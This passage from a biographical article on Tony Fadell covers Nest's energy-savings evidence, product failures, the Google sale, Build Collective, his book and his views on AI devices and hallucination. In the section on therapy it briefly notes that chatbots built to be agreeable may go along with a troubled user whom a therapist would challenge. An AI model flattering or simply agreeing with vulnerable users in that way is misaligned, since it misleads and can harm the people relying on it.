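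Google Nest (2024) later gathered eight independent American studies, all completed between 2014 and 2016, in which savings averaged 10 percent for heating and 13 percent for cooling. This simple average counts a study of 25 Florida homes as much as one of 505 in California, but weighting by the number of homes changes the figures only slightly, to about 9 and 14 percent. The choice of studies matters more, because Google Nest left out evaluations of utility rebate programmes, some of which found low or even negative savings. It argues that people who buy smart thermostats are also more likely to have a baby, build an extension or buy an electric car, all of which increase their energy use. The objection is fair, but leaving out these evaluations also removes the least favourable results.

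Park's British figure was lower because all the homes in the trial already had a timer, a room thermostat and radiator valves, so there was less waste to remove. The margin of error was wide, at nearly six percentage points either way on one estimate. The saving was worth only £25 to £40 a year, and the thermostat would take 7.5 to 11 years to repay its installed cost of £279.

Brandon and colleagues are the most sceptical. They criticise Nest's 2015 study for relying on early adopters who had chosen both the thermostat and the tracking service. In their own trials of a Honeywell thermostat, people overrode the schedule about 1.7 times a day, usually to settings that used more energy. The Honeywell did not build its own schedule, so a Nest might have done better, but a thermostat that learns from its owner will also learn wasteful habits.

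American households can reasonably expect to save about 10 percent on heating, and less in mild climates or if they already turn the heating down. Google's store page for the thermostats advertises "up to 31%" off heating and cooling bills. That figure assumes the buyer would otherwise keep the house at 72°F all year.

### Two failures

Nest announced its second product, the Nest Protect smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, in October 2013. It gave a spoken warning before the siren sounded, and the owner could silence it by waving an arm, for example when burnt toast had set it off. Nest then found in its own tests that other movements near the alarm could also silence it and delay a warning in a real fire. It stopped sales on 3 April 2014. In May it recalled 440,000 alarms, but owners could keep them because a software update turned the wave feature off.

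In January 2016 some thermostats drained their batteries and stopped working, leaving homes without heating in midwinter. Nest traced the fault to a remote update it had sent out in December. Customers discovered this failure, whereas Nest had found the earlier one itself, before it was known to have hurt anyone. Nest's terms required customers to settle disputes by arbitration, and nobody sued.

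### The sale to Google

On 13 January 2014 Google announced that it would buy Nest, which had about 280 employees, for $3.2 billion in cash. Google's venture capital arm had already invested in Nest. Google made nearly all its money from advertising and had struggled to sell hardware, while Nest had a popular product and a team with many Apple veterans. Fadell wanted the money and technical support to build a range of connected home products before larger companies did. He would stay in charge, and Nest would keep its brand.

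Nest grew quickly after the sale, in large part by buying other companies. In June 2014 it agreed to pay $555 million for Dropcam, which made home security cameras. Dropcam's co-founder and chief executive, Greg Duffy, left eight months after the takeover. In March 2016 Fadell told a reporter that many of Dropcam's employees had not been as good as Nest hoped. Duffy replied publicly that he regretted selling, and blamed Nest's management for stopping Dropcam's employees from building good products. By then about half of the 100 or so employees had left.

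Duffy also wrote that nearly 500 of Nest's roughly 1,200 employees had left. According to an earlier report, around 70 out of 1,000 had left by November 2015. Duffy's figure is less reliable because he had been gone for a year and was estimating from outside, but losing half of the Dropcam team was still a heavy loss.

In October 2014 Nest bought Revolv, which made a hub for controlling lights, locks and other devices. Nest wanted Revolv's engineers and stopped selling the hub at once. In early 2016 it announced that it would shut down the online service on 15 May, which would make every hub useless. Customers had paid several hundred dollars for a hub with a "lifetime subscription", and Nest argued that this meant the lifetime of the device. Few people owned a hub, but the news spread widely in April, and Google's own employees criticised the decision. Nest later offered refunds.

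In August 2015, Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, with Nest as a separate subsidiary. Investors could now see how much Alphabet's smaller businesses earned. Together, these businesses, including Nest, had revenue of $448 million in 2015 and lost more than $3.5 billion. Press reports put Nest's share of the revenue at about $340 million, which was respectable for a young hardware company but disappointing after a $3.2 billion purchase.

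Former employees told reporters that Fadell was harsh and controlled too much, and that products were late. The product record partly supports them. Between the sale and his departure, Nest's staff roughly quadrupled. In that time the company released new versions of its thermostat and smoke alarm and a camera based on Dropcam's, but it entered no new product category after buying Dropcam in mid-2014.

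### Fadell's resignation

Fadell announced his resignation on 3 June 2016 and moved to an advisory role at Alphabet. He said the change had been in progress since late 2015, before the worst of the publicity. Marwan Fawaz, a former Motorola executive, took over.

In *Build*, Fadell blames the reorganisation. He writes that he sold Nest expecting Google's support, but under Alphabet it had to stand on its own and control its costs. He says Alphabet then decided to sell Nest, he left because he could not support that, and Alphabet then changed its mind. The timing fits his account, but he says less about the complaints from his own staff, which could also help explain his departure.

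He also describes a clash of cultures. In the book he objects to perks of the kind Google offered, such as free meals and massages, because he thinks they make employees feel entitled. By contrast, he recalls in his interview with the Academy of Achievement that the iPod team at Apple felt "we had to earn our right to be there". The comparison is a little unfair to Google, which was one of the richest companies in the world when Fadell joined it, while Apple had been barely breaking even when he started there.

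In 2017, a year after leaving Nest, Fadell said he sometimes woke "in cold sweats" wondering "what did we bring to the world?" He was thinking mainly of smartphones and what constant access to screens and false information might do to people.

### Nest after Fadell

Nest operated as a separate Alphabet company for less than three years. In February 2018 Google merged it into its hardware division, and Rogers soon announced that he was leaving too. Fawaz stepped down that July. In 2019 Google put the Nest name on all its home products, including speakers that Nest had never worked on, and began closing the programme through which other companies' devices connected to Nest's.

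Google still sells thermostats under the Nest name. A cheaper model released in 2020 had no learning features, but a fourth generation of the Nest Learning Thermostat came out in August 2024. Google said in March 2025 that it would stop making the Nest Protect.

On 25 October 2025, exactly 14 years after Nest announced the original thermostat, Google ended support for the first two generations. Owners could still control the heating from the thermostat itself but not by phone, and features that depended on Google's servers stopped working. By mid-November, outside programmers had released software that restored some of those features.

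## Build Collective, the book "Build" and his views on AI, 2016–2026

Fadell started investing in startups while he was still running Nest. By the time he left in June 2016, he had invested in about 100 companies and felt a need to coach them, according to a Bloomberg interview that IndustryWeek carried. He coached them through Future Shape, a firm he later renamed Build Collective.

### How Build Collective works

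Build Collective says on its website that it "invests its money and time" in engineers and scientists, a line that Divecha (2024) quotes in *A Legacy Of Disruption*, an interview for Entrepreneur Middle East. This suggests that Fadell is largely investing his own fortune, whereas venture capitalists mostly invest money from pension funds and other outsiders. *From software to hardware* (2026), an account by the investment firm Insight Partners of a talk Fadell gave in October 2025, describes Build Collective as a fund but names no outside investors.

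Insight Partners says the portfolio has about 150 companies, while Divecha writes that the firm is coaching more than 200. The numbers may differ because Build Collective could advise a startup without owning part of it, and because some of its companies will have failed or been sold. The 150 figure is more recent and refers to investments, so it is the better estimate of the portfolio's size.

Fadell favours deep tech companies, which depend on new science or engineering, and wants them to benefit the climate, health or society. He is on the board of Orionis, which is developing a cancer vaccine. In February 2024 he said the vaccine was in trials and "it's working", but he was speaking as an investor and the trials had not finished. He also works with Prenuvo, which sells full-body MRI scans outside the ordinary health system. The American College of Radiology said in 2023 that there was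 too little evidence to recommend such scans for people with no symptoms or particular risks.

Fadell advises founders to start with what he calls pain, a problem people already have, perhaps without noticing it. A new technology should remove the pain and, ideally, let people do something they could not do before. He sits on several boards and, according to AppleInsider, acts as a "shadow CEO" at other companies, advising the chief executive on technology.

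Fadell has also demonstrated this work in public. MIT's Morningside Academy for Design named him its first designer in residence, for autumn 2025 and January 2026 (Zollinger, 2025, *iPod inventor and Nest founder Tony Fadell named MAD's Inaugural Designer*). At the end of the residency he held an open working session with MIT startups, modelled on Build Collective's meetings with its own companies. *Making Things Worth Making* (MIT Morningside Academy for Design, 2026) lists as one of its main subjects the customer journey, which is everything a customer goes through with a product, from first hearing about it to getting help when it breaks.

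### Smartex

Fadell has given money and time to Smartex, a company founded in Porto in 2018 that uses AI to find faults in fabric. In most textile mills a worker watches the cloth roll past all day, looking for holes, the wrong yarn or a colour that doesn't match a swatch. In *iPhone designer Tony Fadell's next big thing* (Edwards, 2026), Fadell says the results are subjective and can depend on whether it is a Friday afternoon.

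In November 2026, the company launched Smartex Inspect, a set of cameras that a mill attaches to its existing machines. The software has to allow for changes in lighting, the speed of the cloth and small variations in colour before it can judge the fabric against each customer's standard. Smartex has a library of 50 billion fabric images to help with this. A second product, Smartex IQ, analyses data from the company's systems for the businesses that make and buy the fabric.

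Build Collective and Lightspeed Venture Partners led a $24.7 million funding round for Smartex in 2022, according to *Tony Fadell chairs AI fabric startup Smartex* (Stan, 2026). Fadell has invested about $10 million in all, and he became the company's chairman in November 2026. Smartex then had about 65 employees and 800 of its older systems installed in ten countries, but its annual revenue was in the low millions of dollars. Its valuation in 2022 was $55 million, and its chief executive, Max Easton, would not give a newer figure.

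Easton estimates that Smartex could save the clothing company H&M $100 million a year. Brands order about 5 percent more fabric than they need because some of it will be unusable. He puts this surplus at 2.5 billion metres a year, worth $10 billion at $4 a metre. Edwards attributes the whole amount to H&M, which can't be right, because if $10 billion is 5 percent of the fabric, the total would be $200 billion, many times H&M's annual sales. The figure probably describes the whole clothing industry, so the estimate for H&M has little support. H&M is a launch customer, but it also owns part of Smartex, so its order is weaker evidence than one from a company with no stake.

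Smartex says its cameras work three times as fast as a human inspector. Neither Edwards nor Stan reports how many faults the cameras miss, although Fadell has criticised other AI companies for leaving out this kind of information.

### The book

Fadell published *Build: An Unorthodox Guide to Making Things Worth Making* in May 2022. He had been giving the same advice to one founder after another and wanted it in one place. The book's six parts follow a career from a first job to chief executive, with managing people, designing a product, starting a business and building a team in between. He argues that founders can learn from projects that are decades old because human nature doesn't change, even though technology does.

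One of his rules is to design the whole customer journey, including the dull parts. When Nest asked people to test its thermostat at home, installation took them about an hour. They spent half of that time looking for tools, so Nest put a small screwdriver in the box.

Fadell also separates decisions that data can settle from those that depend on opinion. He thinks the first version of a new product needs more opinion, because nobody has used it yet. He gave Lenny's Newsletter the example of the argument over whether the iPhone needed a physical keyboard. He looked at how fast people typed on the touch screen, how many errors they made and how they corrected them, and concluded that the screen was worse than real keys but good enough. Some colleagues still disagreed, and the data did not clearly favour either side, so the decision came down to judgement. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't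 help anyone tell good judgement from bad, since General Magic's engineers also trusted their own opinions and hardly anyone bought what they made.

Fadell also tells founders to expect three generations: one to make the product, one to fix it and one to build a profitable business. The iPod fits this pattern well, because its sales took off only after Apple had improved it and made it work with Windows. Philips's handhelds fit less well, since Philips followed the Velo 1 with a faster model and still gave up. A founder whose second version has failed can't know whether their product is more like the iPod or the Velo.

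The most contentious advice concerns difficult bosses. Fadell distinguishes people who are harsh because they want control or credit from "mission-driven" ones who are harsh because they care about the product. Benzinga's *iPod Co-Creator Tony Fadell Dismisses ChatGPT Type LLMs* (2024) reported that he was still defending the second kind. But bosses get to judge their own motives. Some of Nest's employees described "an atmosphere of fear" there, and knowing that Fadell cared about the product would not have helped them much.

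*Build* became a New York Times bestseller, and Fadell told Divecha that his proceeds go into a fund for climate startups. The book is more useful as an account of how he worked than as evidence for general rules, since he chose the examples himself and remembers some of them generously. In MacRumors' *Tony Fadell Discusses His New Book, Early Days of iPhone and iPod* (2022), for instance, he contrasts Google with Apple under Steve Jobs, where he says "every single thing that was tried" needed to ship. But his own team tried an iPhone with a click wheel, and Apple dropped it.

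### The hallucination figure, 2024

Fadell's best-known remarks on AI are about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products. An LLM learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. A false sentence can be as fluent as a true one, so the system sometimes presents made-up information as fact, which researchers call hallucination.

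In October 2024, Fadell said at TechCrunch Disrupt, a startup conference in San Francisco, that he had been working on AI for 15 years. "I'm not just spouting shit. I'm not Sam Altman, okay?" he added, referring to the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Some of the audience gasped. According to Slashdot's *'I'm Not Just Spouting Shit'* (2024), a summary of TechCrunch's report, Fadell wanted more specialised systems instead of general-purpose LLMs, and government rules to make AI more transparent.

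Fifteen years is about right if he counts from his business plan for Nest. The thermostat used machine learning to predict temperatures and habits, which gave him little direct experience of software that generates text. Insight Partners calls the thermostat arguably the first consumer product with real AI, but Apple had released Siri, its voice assistant, with the iPhone 4S less than two weeks before Nest announced the thermostat.

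To show the danger, Fadell cited a University of Michigan study that he said had found hallucinations in 90 percent of patient reports written by ChatGPT. "Those could kill people," he said. He seems to have got this wrong, most likely by confusing it with an Associated Press report from a few days earlier about Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text software. In that report, a University of Michigan researcher said he had found hallucinations in eight out of ten of the public-meeting transcripts he inspected. A Slashdot reader suggested this explanation as soon as the site's summary of Fadell's remarks appeared.

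Fadell may have mixed up two parts of the same article, because the Associated Press also found that hospitals were using Whisper. The company Nabla had built a tool on Whisper that more than 30,000 clinicians were using to transcribe and summarise their conversations with patients. The tool erased the original recordings, so doctors could not check the transcripts against them. Nabla said it knew about the hallucinations and was working on them.

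Fadell is an investor in Nabla. In Newcomer Podcast's *Tony Fadell Unfiltered on Apple, OpenAI & the Next Big Device* (2026), he cites it as an example of how to do AI properly, with a narrow subject and strict limits on what the system will answer. Nabla had adapted Whisper, a general product, to medical language. But a specialised system can inherit the faults of the general one it is built on, so the distinction he draws between them is less reassuring than it sounds.

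### Errors, therapy and data centres, 2025

In his October 2025 talk, Fadell made the same complaint more carefully, saying that AI often "works brilliantly" but that nobody had good statistics on where it failed. This lack of data matters much more for a medical or legal tool than for a photo filter. He compared LLMs to a know-it-all he would never hire, because they sound right whether or not they are.

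Fadell advises companies to use AI first in the "back of house", where employees can check its work before a customer sees it. He thinks medical note-taking and insurance coding give the best returns, and he called AI customer support "absolutely horrible". These views match his investments, which include Smartex and companies in medical imaging and clinical documentation. He may have invested because he held these views, but he also stands to gain if buyers adopt them.

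Fadell also worries about people using chatbots as therapists. Developers tend to make chatbots agreeable, so a chatbot may agree with a troubled user whom a human therapist would challenge. He has backed a company whose AI, trained on data from real therapy, plays the other person in a difficult conversation so the user can practise. He gave no evidence that this works better.

He was gloomier about small open models, which anyone can download and run on a phone. He fears terrorists could use them to help make biological weapons, and said there was "not going to be a regulatory way of stopping it". A year earlier he had asked governments to regulate AI. The two positions are compatible, since a government can inspect a company's product more easily than a file people have already copied. He thinks quantum computers may be easier to control, because they are still expensive enough to track.

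In 2025, Fadell also argued that companies were building too many data centres. He said that the year's investment in them was as large as Singapore's economy, while AI brought in only about $30 billion. He expected much of the work to move to edge computing, running software on the user's device instead of in a data centre. As models shrink, a phone or laptop can handle more requests by itself, and the user no longer has to pay for each one. He doubted that people would pay $200 or more a month for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users.

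Fadell underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, by Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Revenue is not profit, and Fadell could still be right that companies have overbuilt, but the gap he pointed to has narrowed much faster than he expected.

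### Devices and trust, 2026

Fadell spent much of 2026 talking about the devices people will use for AI. He thinks an assistant needs context, meaning information about its owner and what is going on around them. For example, someone on a station platform might ask, "When's the next one?" An assistant with access to the time, the owner's location and their calendar could answer without having to ask several questions first.

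He also says AI hallucinates less when it has the best context. That is often true, but good context doesn't eliminate hallucinations. The transcription model Whisper had the entire recording and still added sentences that no one had spoken.

No single device can collect all this information, so Fadell wants several to work together in what he calls a federation of devices. In the podcast he describes earphones that separate speech from noise, a phone that interprets the speech and a data centre that does the heavier reasoning. Background software would keep track of which device the owner was using. In a July 2026 column for CNET, quoted at length in 9to5Mac's *Our choice of AI assistant really matters, says Tony Fadell*, he argued that whoever controls the federation can build the most trusted and valuable assistant.

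In the same column he warned that such an assistant might be "too powerful and addictive". It would know its owner better than most people do, and it would never lose patience or judge. He had expressed similar regrets about smartphones in 2017, and this time he wants designers to consider the problem before the product is widespread. But those same qualities would also make the assistant useful, and he has not explained how a designer could keep it useful without making it too powerful and addictive.

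Fadell thinks Apple is in the best position to build an AI personal assistant. At MIT's Future Fest in the autumn of 2026, he showed the audience three AI gadgets that had failed: the Rabbit R1, the Humane Ai Pin and the Limitless pendant. The Chinese trade site RFID世界网 relays his remarks from TechCrunch in *iPod之父：为什么我认为苹果依然会引领AI硬件时代？* (2026). He said the gadgets had met no real need, and that fewer than 0.01 percent of people had ever had a personal assistant, so most had no idea what to do with one. He said it had taken him years to trust his own human assistants with his bank and his most sensitive information. Apple was the only company he could think of that could earn that trust, partly because an agent would have to run on the owner's device to be safe, but he said it still lacked some of the necessary AI.

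In 2024 Fadell publicly praised Apple's cautious AI rollout, according to Business Insider's *'Father of the iPod' says Apple's staggered AI rollout is smart* (2024). But in the January 2026 podcast, recorded when his name was circulating as a possible successor to Tim Cook, he called the company's advertising of an "AI-first phone" "complete bullshit". He says he nearly posted something nasty about the advertising but held back.

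Fadell has a less flattering theory about why OpenAI is developing a device with Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design. In November he told Edwards (2026), in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*, that OpenAI needs its own hardware because it can't collect enough context through other companies' phones. Apple limits what an app can learn from an iPhone's microphone, camera and other sensors. OpenAI could avoid those limits by making what Fadell calls a stripped-down smartphone without a screen, with its own sensors. The owner would connect it to their phone once, like a pair of headphones, and it would send everything it collected to OpenAI through the phone.

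This slightly overstates Apple's control. An iPhone app can use the camera, microphone or location if the owner agrees, and at MIT Fadell said the difficulty was too many permission requests. But Apple also restricts what an app can do in the background, where an always-listening assistant would need to run.

Altman has given a different reason. When OpenAI bought Ive's hardware startup in May 2025, he complained that to ask ChatGPT a question he had to get out a laptop, open a browser, type and explain the background, and he thought there should be a better way to use the technology. Later that year he compared using a phone to walking through Times Square and said he wanted a calmer device that understood its owner's whole life. The two explanations overlap more than Fadell admits, since a device can't understand someone's life without collecting a lot of information about it.

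In January Fadell guessed that the device would be something like a pen. *OpenAI's Rumored Smart Speaker Sounds More Like a… Squirming AI Robot?* (Barr, 2026) reports that by August, Bloomberg's anonymous sources were describing a doughnut-shaped smart speaker about the size of a hockey puck, with moving parts. OpenAI is expected to launch it in 2027. A speaker could listen to a household all day, which fits Fadell's theory, but it would collect much less information than a pen about what its owner does away from home.
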